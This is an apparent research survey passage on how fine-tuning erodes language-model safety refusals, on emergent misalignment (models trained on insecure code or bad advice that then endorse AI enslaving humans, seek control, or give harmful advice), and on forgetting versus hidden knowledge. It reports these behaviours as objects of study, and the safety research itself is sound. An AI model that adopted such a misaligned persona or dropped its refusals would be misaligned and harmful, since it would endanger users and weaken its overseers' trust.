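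Guo and colleagues trace the fragility of refusals to the model's late layers. In their account, safety training mainly teaches these layers to turn an internal representation of a harmful request into a refusal. Harmless fine-tuning disturbs this last stage, which they call routing, but leaves the representation largely intact.

They estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 harmful requests paired with refusals, and again from 100 science questions paired with correct answers. The strongest direction in each matrix held 49.1% of the curvature in the top 64 directions for refusals and 27.1% for science. In the second-to-last layer, the shares were 71.8% and 22.3%. Unlike Springer and colleagues, they compared refusals with another skill. But refusals resemble one another much more than science answers do, and similar answers tend to have similar gradients, which may alone explain some of the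 concentration.

These shares were measured before the model received extra safety training, which then lowered the highest curvature for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that safety-trained models are fragile because their refusals sit in steep directions.

The measurement method may explain the drop. The measurements used fixed refusals from the safety training set, and the gradient of an answer's log-probability shrinks as the answer's probability approaches 1. In a simple choice between two replies, the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability of the given reply, so raising that probability from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the squared gradient 100 times smaller.

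After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the curvature for refusals rose by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer's down-projection, the matrix that writes the output of the layer's feed-forward block back into the token's list of numbers. For science, it rose by a factor of 1.2. Guo and colleagues attribute the failure of refusals to this late-layer sharpening. But they measured it after the refusals had already become less probable, which by itself makes the refusals' gradients larger, so the sharpening could be a result of the failure. That would not explain why curvature continued to fall in the middle layers.

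They next applied the output layer to the activations inside each layer, to see which tokens the model favoured at that point. In the damaged model, support for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but support for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. This suggests that fine-tuning outweighed the refusal signal without erasing it.

The next experiment used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another during a run. Copying the last layer's activations at the start of the reply from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal over compliance. Copying in the other direction made the safe model favour compliance. These results are not decisive, because only a normalisation and the output layer follow the last layer, so a patch there is almost bound to transfer the behaviour. Patches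 at earlier layers had smaller effects, which is better evidence that late layers contribute, though it does not show that the down-projection is responsible.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the damage came from a few examples whose gradients conflict with safety. They used two rankings from earlier research to choose Alpaca examples with low conflict, then fine-tuned three versions of Llama on them. Unsafe replies reached 53% to 71%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. The largest reduction from choosing low-conflict examples was 29 percentage points. They conclude that strong conflict makes the damage worse but is not necessary for it. But even the least conflicting examples in a dataset may still overlap with refusals, so the result does not rule out overlap as the cause.

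Refusals were also easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples reduced unsafe replies to zero, and after fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 were enough. Even without further training, starting each reply with an apology cut unsafe replies from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version of the model with the most safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version with less. This fits the idea that the model could still refuse, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because a refusal naturally follows an apology anyway.

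A model that refuses too much could also score zero unsafe replies. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) mixed examples of refusals and of harmless compliance into the fine-tuning of Mistral-7B. On average, unsafe replies fell 51.1 percentage points below the original model's level, but refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose by 53.4 points. The knowledge tests that Guo and colleagues ran after recovery would not detect such a change.

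### Does safety depend on a few weights?

Much of the evidence that safety depends on a small, fragile mechanism comes from pruning, which sets selected weights to zero. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2-chat. They estimated how much each weight mattered for refusals and, separately, for ordinary instructions. Removing less than 3% of the weights, those that mattered for refusals but little for ordinary instructions, made the 7-billion-weight model comply with nearly all harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before.

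A fall from 58% to 50% would remove about two-fifths of the model's accuracy above guessing. Guessing would score about 37.5%, since three of the six tests offer two options and the other three usually offer four. Removing directions gives cleaner evidence. In one experiment, the team removed a few directions that mattered mainly for refusals, and the model complied with 71% of harmful requests but lost no accuracy.

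Wei and colleagues reached the 3% figure by leaving out weights that general abilities also need, so it covers only the part of the safety mechanism that a model can lose without losing much else. Later papers, including the one by Springer and colleagues, cite it as evidence that safety occupies a small part of the model. But refusals depend on shared weights as well. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights most important for refusals without excluding the shared ones, accuracy fell to about 35%, roughly the level of guessing. Removing only the most important direction lowered accuracy to 38%.

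If fine-tuning broke refusals by overwriting a few weights that refusals depend on, freezing those weights should preserve the refusals. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmless Alpaca examples while freezing increasing shares of its weights, beginning with those most important for refusals. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that it then answered.

| Alpaca examples | No weights frozen | 48% frozen | 67% frozen |
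|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53 | 34 | 23 |
| 50 | 91 | 91 | 85 |
| 100 | 94 | 94 | 89 |

Freezing weights helped only when there was very little training. The team suggests that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism. This is strong evidence against the overwriting explanation, but not against the other two, because a steep direction in the Fisher matrix can combine small changes to many weights, including unfrozen ones, and a change in routing could also arise outside the frozen weights.

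### Concentrated does not mean separate

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether safety has its own directions. For five open Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted the base model's weights from those of the version with instruction and safety training. They treated the strongest singular directions of this difference, the alignment update, as candidate safety directions.

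They then trained the aligned models further, on maths problems in one experiment and on unsafe answers in another, and kept only part of each new update. If the candidate directions were specific to safety, they should have contributed more to the change in harmfulness than to the gain in maths. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Part of the new update kept | Maths accuracy after maths training (%) | Harmfulness after unsafe training (1 to 5) |
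|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 1.55 |
| In a random quarter of the directions | 50 | 1.66 |
| In the strongest quarter of the directions | 53 | 1.80 |
| All | 61 | 2.09 |

The strongest directions increased both maths accuracy and harmfulness. Removing them from an update that combined the two kinds of training reduced both, with no selective benefit for safety. MMLU scores stayed steady throughout, so a general loss of ability does not explain the result. Tests on ten separate layers of one model found no layer where the effects on safety and maths could be separated.

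Ponkshe and colleagues also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlapped. Every pair overlapped more than expected by chance, and the maths and unsafe updates overlapped most. They had expected the most overlap between the alignment and unsafe updates, since those push safety in opposite ways. This result is less conclusive than it appears, because the freezing experiment suggests that training can undo refusals by a different route from the one that created them. If so, the alignment and unsafe updates need not share many directions.

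An alignment update also contains much besides safety, such as the ability to follow instructions. To isolate safety, the team trained base models only on safe answers. But the two resulting Llama models with reported ratings still scored 3.41 and 3.54 out of 5 for harmfulness, down from 4.13 and 4.27. Because the training made these models only a little safer, their updates are a weak test of where safety lies.

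The paper by Ponkshe and colleagues seems to contradict research by Arditi and colleagues, who found that removing one direction from the activations of each of 13 open models nearly eliminated refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such a direction can control refusals in a given model, but they deny that this makes the direction specific to safety or stable under further training.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that training Mistral on refusals and harmless compliance led to fewer unsafe replies than training it to match its original outputs, even though the first method rotated the refusal direction further. After the same kind of training, Llama-3-8B kept most of its refusals even when the refusal direction was removed. An unchanged refusal direction is therefore not a reliable sign that a model will keep refusing.

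### Where the explanations conflict

Refusals can depend on a few steep directions that other abilities also use, so the results of Ponkshe and colleagues do not refute the concentration that the other two teams report. Ponkshe's team also examined much larger regions. In a 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix, even 20 output directions allow 40,960 independent weight changes, and one steep Fisher direction could easily go unnoticed among them.

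The accounts disagree about how the damage starts. Springer and colleagues assume that a harmless task's first gradient barely touches the directions that matter for refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues found shared directions, which suggests some overlap from the beginning, although they compared finished updates instead of first gradients. If the first gradients do overlap, ordinary gradient overlap is enough to explain the damage, and bending is at most an additional cause.

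Testing this should take a moderate amount of compute. The theory needs only the product Hg, not the whole of H, and two gradient calculations can approximate that product, one at the starting weights and one after a tiny step along g. The average squared dot product of Hg with the gradients of about 100 refusals then estimates γ², and the same calculation with g in place of Hg gives the initial overlap. Researchers could also track the log-probability of refusals during the first few steps. Damage that grows with the square of training time would favour initial overlap, and damage that grows with the fourth power would favour bending.

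The accounts also concern different parts of the model. Guo and colleagues locate the main change in the down-projections of the last layers, while Springer and colleagues found the greatest overlap in the query and key matrices, which determine how attention selects information from other tokens. Restoring each group of matrices to its original values in a damaged model and comparing the refusal rates would show which group matters more. Measuring curvature every few steps would show whether the late sharpening comes before or after the loss of refusals.

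To test whether safety is separable, researchers could take an update from harmless fine-tuning and remove only the part along the directions to which refusals are most sensitive. As a control, they could remove a part of equal length along other directions. If refusals returned while the new skill and general knowledge stayed intact, safety would be more separable than Ponkshe and colleagues conclude. If all three changed together, their account would hold even for the most sensitive directions.

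## Why does narrow training sometimes change a model's conduct everywhere?

Fine-tuning a model to give one kind of bad answer, such as code with hidden flaws, can also lead it to recommend crimes or praise Nazi ideology when it is asked harmless questions about other subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. By contrast, a model that has only lost its refusals complies with harmful requests but usually still gives harmless answers to harmless questions.

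### From insecure code to harmful advice

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe how they discovered the effect, which they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a safety-trained chat model from OpenAI, on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of similar requests. The team also asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Of its answers, 20% were misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning. In some, the model wrote that AI should enslave humans.

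Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for a class. The flawed code alone is therefore not enough, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the data imply. They also trained models to comply with harmful requests. Those models complied but did not show the same broad misconduct, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused explicit harmful requests.

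The rate of misaligned answers varies greatly between models. It rose to about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and was close to zero in weaker models. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the original team's figure for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model, as 4.7%. Other researchers reached rates of up to 40% by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports. Even training on number sequences can cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed the instruction from the data. The resulting lists often contained numbers such as 666 and 911, and a model trained on them gave misaligned answers, mostly to questions formatted like the training prompts.

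Loss of safety training cannot be the main cause. Betley and colleagues found the effect in a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had only been pretrained before the narrow fine-tuning, although that model answered everything in code, which made it hard to separate insecure code from broader misconduct. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect to a similar degree in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests.

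In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of conduct separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same rate on the original eight questions could differ widely in what they did wrong. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect also depends on seemingly minor features of the training data, such as the length of the answers.

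### The cheaper of two solutions

A model could fit a dataset of bad medical advice by giving bad advice only about medicine (the narrow solution) or about everything (the broad solution). The training loss covers only the medical prompts, so it does not penalise bad advice on other subjects. Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that training finds the broad solution because it is easier to reach. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that they found the broad solution had a lower loss, was more stable, and had more influence on the model's predictions of pretraining text. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the broad solution as more efficient and stable.

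A small example shows how a broad solution can be more efficient. Suppose a model's medical answers have harmfulness 2c + m and all its other answers have harmfulness 2c, where c is a weight that every topic shares and m is a weight that affects only medicine. Both weights start at zero, and fitting the training data requires a medical harmfulness of 5.

| Update (c, m) | Length | Medical harmfulness | Harmfulness elsewhere |
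|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: (2, 1) | 2.24 | 5 | 4 |
| Narrow: (0, 5) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Narrow, at the broad update's length: (0, 2.24) | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0 |
| Broad, with a length penalty: (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | 2.5 | 2 |

At equal length, the broad update fits the data perfectly and the narrow one gets less than halfway. As in the earlier example with two weights, gradient descent finds the shortest update, which here is the broad one. A length penalty makes the model learn less but leaves harmfulness elsewhere at 80% of medical harmfulness. If real models resemble this example, the shortest update that teaches the narrow task is a broad one, and keeping updates short may favour the change a developer wants to avoid. The example assumes that the shared weight has the stronger effect. If the two effects were reversed, the shortest update would still make the model harmful elsewhere, but much less so.

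The broad solution's stability, meaning the low curvature of the loss around it, is a separate advantage. Training is noisy, so a model is more likely to settle in a stable solution and stay there. On this account, a narrow solution should need continued pressure from outside the dataset, such as a KL penalty on changes to answers about other subjects. Once that pressure stops, the model may drift towards the broad solution.

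### A search for narrower solutions

Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to reach a less harmful solution without changing the data or the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with LoRA on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. Some schedules lowered it smoothly, some restarted it partway, and others cycled it up and down in three patterns. The team then looked for pairs of runs in which one fitted the training data better than the other yet scored higher for alignment.

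On the original team's set of 24 questions, the largest such gap was 16 to 17 points out of 100. It shrank to about 4 points with 200 general questions and about 2 with 320 questions designed to reveal harmful conduct. The largest of many noisy differences tends to look big in a small sample, so the early gaps were probably due to chance. Across the runs, lower training loss went with more misalignment, and on the 320 questions the loss and the alignment score correlated at 0.84.

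This is only weak evidence that better solutions are hard to find. A learning-rate schedule changes the path of training but not the objective, and the runs' loss curves mostly converged. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the runs may have reached the same solution. Their result does suggest that developers can't rely on adjusting the learning rate to avoid the problem. Betley and colleagues likewise found that stopping early is unlikely to help, because the model's skill at the narrow task and its broader misconduct did not develop in clearly separate stages.

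Zhang and colleagues also asked why some questions bring out much worse answers than others. The pretrained model's harmlessness score on a question, measured before any instruction or safety training, had an average correlation of about 0.3 with the score after narrow fine-tuning. The activations a question produced before narrow fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in scores afterwards. The scores therefore depend partly on what the model already represents and partly on the dataset, since different datasets gave different scores on the same questions.

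They then measured how much each test question's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts. The greater the overlap, the more closely the question's activations followed the shift that fine-tuning caused in the training prompts' activations. In a middle layer, a curve fitted to this relationship explained 84% of the variation, compared with 3% when they used random directions instead of the training prompts' directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%. Shared features would produce the same pattern after any fine-tuning, harmful or not.

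### Characters learned in pretraining

Overlap can explain why a change spreads to other subjects, but not why the new answers are malicious instead of merely wrong. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation. To predict novels, speeches and forum discussions, a model has to imitate many kinds of people and characters, which the paper calls personas. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant.

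On this account, each training example makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. A character who slips flaws into another person's code is probably unethical and may well be malicious, and a malicious character would also give harmful advice about other things. But if a student asked for the flawed code, writing it is cooperative. The account therefore predicts what Betley and colleagues found in their control experiment, where the same insecure code had a different effect when the user had requested it.

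This explanation also predicts broad changes unrelated to harm. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true for most of the 1880s. A character who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century, and the model apparently adopted the period along with the vocabulary. Researchers call such results "weird generalization".

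Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for personas inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into millions of features, each with its own direction. They trained it on activations from pretraining text because they expected the relevant features to form during pretraining. They then compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, picked the 1,000 that had strengthened most, and tested the effect of adding each one to the model's activations.

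Ten features had a particularly strong effect on misalignment. The team called the most influential one the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour, at least in GPT-4o, but it does not show that fine-tuning has to work through this feature.

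Reinforcement learning provides further support. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in narrow subjects. The grader returned only a score, so this training included no examples written by a malicious author, but the model still became broadly misaligned in many cases. The reasoning it wrote before answering sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. They conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

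A result from Zhang and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They fine-tuned models on chemistry answers people posted on a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but so did the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. A popular chemistry answer should suggest a knowledgeable and helpful author. Ordinary damage to safety training may account for part of the effect here, though it cannot explain emergent misalignment in general.

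### One evil character or several local changes

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) predict that a fine-tuned model misbehaves most on prompts it represents much like the training data, and less as prompts become more distant. They reject the idea that the model switches to a general evil persona. To test their prediction, they took 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and, before fine-tuning, measured how far each prompt's activations lay from the average of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts received worse answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure is based on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer that gave the best result, so individual answers are less predictable than it suggests.

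The form of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote conversational datasets as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. The persona account would not obviously predict such a large drop, because dangerous medical advice suggests the same character whether it is written as conversation or as a Python function.

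They next calculated a "misalignment direction" for each fine-tuned model, based on how its activations differed between misaligned and aligned answers. In Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its share of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised it to 15.3%.

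Finally, Li and colleagues instructed ordinary models to act evil. The resulting misconduct showed no consistent relation to distance from the fine-tuning data, and they take this as evidence that fine-tuning does not work by changing the persona. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the near-zero average correlation combined −0.66 in one model with +0.69 in another. An instruction to be evil also applies equally to every prompt, whereas a persona learned from medical examples could well be stronger in conversations that resemble them. The experiments are evidence against a uniform switch to one evil character, but not against every explanation based on personas.

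Other findings suggest that different datasets change a model in partly different ways. Drake and Eberstadt compared the misalignment directions for code, medical, financial and sports data in Qwen2.5-32B, after correcting for the tendency of all activations to point in similar directions. Code and medicine had a cosine of 0.27, and the other five pairs had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice tended to recommend harmful actions. However, some of the machinery is shared. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, by their link to misalignment, and three of the top five were the same in every fine-tuned model it examined.

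### Limits on the update

The weight-space and persona accounts are compatible. Marks and colleagues argue that neural networks tend to reuse what they have already learned, and a persona learned in pretraining is available for reuse. This would explain why the broad solution needs so little change to the weights. Drake and Eberstadt tested whether restricting an update pushes a model towards the broad solution.

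Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. Over four runs of each method, 3.4% of answers were misaligned after rank-32 LoRA and 0.3% after training all the weights. They then compared LoRA ranks, with a single run for each. Misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, while insecure code in the model's answers rose from 1.4% to 5.4%. They suggest that a low-rank update cannot build a dedicated solution for insecure code, so training uses the model's existing persona instead.

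This explanation applies only in some cases. The pattern did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of the model, where misalignment was low at every rank. It also did not hold for training on bad medical advice, which led to 25.1% misaligned answers with LoRA and 22.1% when all the weights were trained. Drake and Eberstadt propose that medical advice lies closer to general misconduct in the model's representations, so even an unrestricted update ends up there. But they call their direct measure of this distance weak.

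Because rank does not limit an update's length, they also trained all the weights on insecure code with a length penalty. As they strengthened the penalty, insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero, and misaligned answers rose from 0.12% to 1.12%. The weight-space account predicts a rise, but this one is small and comes from one run per setting, and a model trained on good medical advice had reached 1.00%. The penalty did not create broad misconduct where there had been almost none, but this experiment cannot show whether it would reduce misconduct that is already common. Repeating the experiment with bad medical advice would show whether a shorter update keeps the harm within medicine or only weakens it everywhere.

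## Is the old behaviour erased or only harder to reach?

A model that stops giving a correct answer may still hold the information behind it. Most tests count only the model's top answer, so a correct answer that slips from first place to second scores the same as one the model never knew. To look for surviving knowledge, researchers briefly retrain the model on some of the old material and test it on the rest, train a small classifier (a probe) to read the answer from the model's activations, or subtract part of the weight update. Any of these can show that information survived, but failing to find it doesn't prove that it is gone, because another method might find it. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), which studies private data in language models, therefore calls information "hidden" when direct questions rarely recover it, without assuming that it is either deleted or intact.

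### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) coined the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance without a matching loss of knowledge. They had noticed that fine-tuning on ten examples could remove a safety-trained model's refusals, and that ten other examples could restore nearly all of them.

In one experiment, researchers controlled what a model knew by inventing biographies with six attributes per person, such as a birthday and a university. They pretrained the model on statements about 100,000 of these people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

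They then retrained saved versions of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. This retraining could restore the habit of answering correctly, but it could not supply the facts needed for the second half. Accuracy on that half was nearly 100% for the version saved after 150 steps and 96% for the final version. Without retraining, the final version's accuracy was about 20%, so lost knowledge explains only a small part of the drop.

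Zheng and colleagues attribute the rest to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply existing knowledge to a task. But the old and new questions had the same format, so it is unclear exactly what changed.

### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*. They invented biographies for two groups, A and B, of 2,000 people each. They split the possible answers for each attribute in half at random, so that A's home towns and employers came from one half and B's from the other. They pretrained a small language model on these biographies, then fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half, without showing it the old biographies again.

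In a model with the usual attention and feed-forward blocks, recall of group A fell to 53% by step 30, recovered to 93% and then slowly declined to 75%. Recall of group B barely changed during the early drop. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts declined only slowly, to 94% after 1,000 steps.

The training data never included group A again, so the facts that came back must have survived the collapse. In a version without feed-forward blocks, recall of A fell to 12%, but for 86% of A's facts the model still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in A's half.

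### How a common shift hides facts

Palit and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a network with two layers. Each fact has a key, which represents the question, and a value, which is the answer. The key is

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

where μ is a direction that all facts share, e is a random direction specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Real questions share structure in a similar way, since "The hometown of … is" stays the same for every person. The first layer turns the key into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A normalisation step rescales this list to a fixed length, and the second layer turns it into logits.

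A training step on a new fact moves an old fact's hidden state in proportion to the overlap between their keys. Because that overlap is about α for every pair, all the old hidden states move together, at a rate of approximately −α times the average error gradient of the new facts.

This average is large only if the errors point in the same direction. At first, the model spreads its guesses about the new people over both halves of the answers. If all the correct answers lie in one half, every error pushes the model towards that half, but if they lie in both, the errors largely cancel.

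In the following example, group A's answers include Boston and Lyon, and the new answers include Cairo and Lima. The common shift adds 4 to the logits of the new answers for every old fact.

| Possible answer | Logit before | Logit after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Boston (correct) | 5 | 5 |
| Lyon | 1 | 1 |
| Cairo | 2 | 6 |
| Lima | 1 | 5 |

The model now answers "Cairo", but Boston still scores 4 points higher than Lyon. The hidden states have all shifted in roughly the same way, so the differences that separate one fact from another remain. Subtracting the common shift would restore the correct answers.

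The collapse comes early because the model learns what the new facts have in common much faster than it learns each fact. With 128 new facts and α = 0.5, the common part of the errors affects a hidden state with a weight of 0.5, which is 64 times the 1/128 weight of a fact's own error.

### Why normalisation withdraws the shift

If a hidden state has a shared part of length s and a perpendicular individual part of length 1, normalising the state to length 1 leaves the individual part with length 1/√(s² + 1). This is 1 when s is 0 and 0.32 when s is 3.

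At first, the individual parts of the new facts point to wrong answers. Making them smaller reduces the loss, so training increases s. Once the model has learned the new facts, their individual parts point to the right answers, and training reduces s to make them stronger. The old facts carry the same shift, so they become readable again too. In symbols,

rate of change of s ∝ σγₛ − sγᵢ

where σ is the length of the individual part, and γₛ and γᵢ measure how strongly the shared and individual directions favour the correct new answers over the model's current predictions. The shared direction can select the right half of the answers but not the right answer within it, so γₛ soon approaches zero. The shift then grows while γᵢ is negative and shrinks once it is positive. Without normalisation, the second term disappears and the collapse is permanent.

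Recovery remains incomplete, partly because training reverses the shift more weakly as the errors on the new facts disappear. The output layer also keeps some of its bias towards the new answers. Meanwhile, each old hidden state drifts towards the answers of the new facts whose keys most resemble its own. This drift differs from fact to fact, and nothing in the training reverses it. Palit and colleagues removed the part of the first layer's update that acts on the shared key direction. When recall was at its lowest, this edit raised it from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, the same edit raised it from 55% to only 91%.

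### Removing one direction from OLMo 2 1B

The team then tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on real text. Before fine-tuning, it recalled 87% of the 422 facts they tracked. In separate runs, they taught it arbitrary facts about invented people and real facts about products and their manufacturers. No new answer began with the same token as a tracked old answer.

At several points in training, they subtracted the strongest singular direction from the update to each of the 112 attention and feed-forward matrices. This direction accounted for about 15% of a typical update's squared length. As a control, they subtracted a random direction of the same length. The table shows the percentage of facts recalled.

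| New facts and training step | Old facts, no edit | Old facts, strongest direction removed | Old facts, random direction removed | New facts, no edit | New facts, strongest direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people, 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 | 90 | 40 |
| Products, 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 | 46 | 25 |
| Products, 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 | 100 | 66 |

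This is good evidence that much of the old knowledge was still in the weights. But the random control is weak, because random steps of this size usually do little. Subtracting a different part of the update, scaled to the same length, would be a stricter test.

The edit also removed much of the new learning. To check whether it only reversed the training, Palit and colleagues compared edited and unedited models that recalled the same share of new facts. When both recalled 66% of the product facts, the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts and the unedited one 72%. The edit therefore does more than reverse the training, but most of its 24-point gain at step 400 came with a loss of new learning.

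Without the edit, old facts recovered during training only when the new facts were about invented people. The researchers suggest that they did not recover when the new facts were about products because a product's type hints at its manufacturer, so the shared direction stays useful and training never removes it. The two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

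Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, saw a similar lasting decline. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B 8,000 real facts it did not know and 8,000 it did. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points and did not recover. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. In another experiment, new facts about entities with realistic names did more damage as their number grew, whereas a million facts about random identifiers did almost none. This supports the role of shared structure, but similar names could increase both the common shift and the drift specific to each fact.

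### Learning one fact after another

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another. After the twentieth, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the first nineteen if they had taught each fact by repeating one statement in two formats, and 46% if they had used 24 varied examples per fact.

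In a second experiment, the model was taught one fact and then ten others. Its accuracy on the first fact was 38 points higher when the later facts were taught with varied examples instead of repeated statements. How the first fact was taught had no clear effect. Repeated statements also moved the weights further, so the benefit of varied examples may come partly from smaller updates.

For some facts taught by repetition, the model answered every question wrong at the end. Yet the log-probability of a sentence stating such a fact typically kept 69% of its increase from when the model learned the fact. About the same share of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact, as we would expect if newer answers were crowding out older ones. But the sentence could also have stayed more probable because the model had learned the general style of such statements. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge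 that they did not show these facts could be recovered.

### Tokens missing from the new data

*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traces part of the damage to the output layer, which has one row of weights, or output embedding, for each token. Each training step lowers the logits of all tokens except the correct one, so training only lowers the logit of a token that never appears in the new data.

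These pushes are tiny, but Adam, the optimiser most developers use for language models, enlarges them. It divides the average gradient by the gradient's typical recent size plus a small constant, ε. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷ and the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the step is 10⁻⁷/(10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁸), or 91%, of the learning rate. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ cuts the step to 0.1% of the learning rate.

Han and colleagues trained several open models on Korean text and measured forgetting as the increase in loss on English and code. Freezing the output weights with the smallest typical gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five stable settings, without reducing what the models learned. Raising ε for the output layer alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven settings.

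This explanation applies mainly when the new text lacks many of the tokens in the old text. When Pythia-410M was trained on maths, tokens that were rare or missing in the new text made up 34% of positions in the old text. The share was 56% for code and 63% for Korean, and forgetting rose in the same order. In ordinary English instruction tuning, raising ε removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting.

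Repairing the output rows after training hardly worked. Subtracting the drift that the missing tokens shared reversed at most 4.6% of the forgetting, and subtracting all of that drift harmed the new learning. Leaving the drift in and removing the rest of the rows' change made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times worse. Han and colleagues infer that this other change had partly offset the drift during training.

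This seems to conflict with the OLMo result, but the two teams edited different weights. Palit and colleagues changed the attention and feed-forward blocks and left the output layer unchanged. Their edit also kept the loss on a sample of ordinary text close to its value before fine-tuning, so the conflict probably doesn't come from measuring recall instead of loss. Timing is also an unlikely explanation, because the edit of the output rows recovered only 1.7% even after 6.7 million tokens, which is fewer than OLMo had seen by step 400. However, a failed edit doesn't prove that the old behaviour was erased. Briefly retraining the model on some of the old text would be a better test.

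### Representation drift across successive updates

In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) measured how the inputs to a model's output layer change over seven consecutive tasks. The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 125 billion weights and a separate memory table for short token sequences. Each task taught it to inflect words in another language. Wu tried three methods: updating only the memory table, training the same LoRA throughout, and training a new LoRA for each task and merging it into the weights.

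| Measure after seven tasks | Original model | Memory table | One LoRA | New LoRA per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift on general maths inputs (%) | – | 26 | 97 | 64 |
| Average drift on learned tasks' inputs (%) | – | 39 | 38 | 30 |
| Average rise in loss on learned tasks | – | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Maths problems solved, of 128 | 71 | 68 | 32 | 94 |
| Maths answers the grader couldn't read | 56 | 59 | 96 | 33 |

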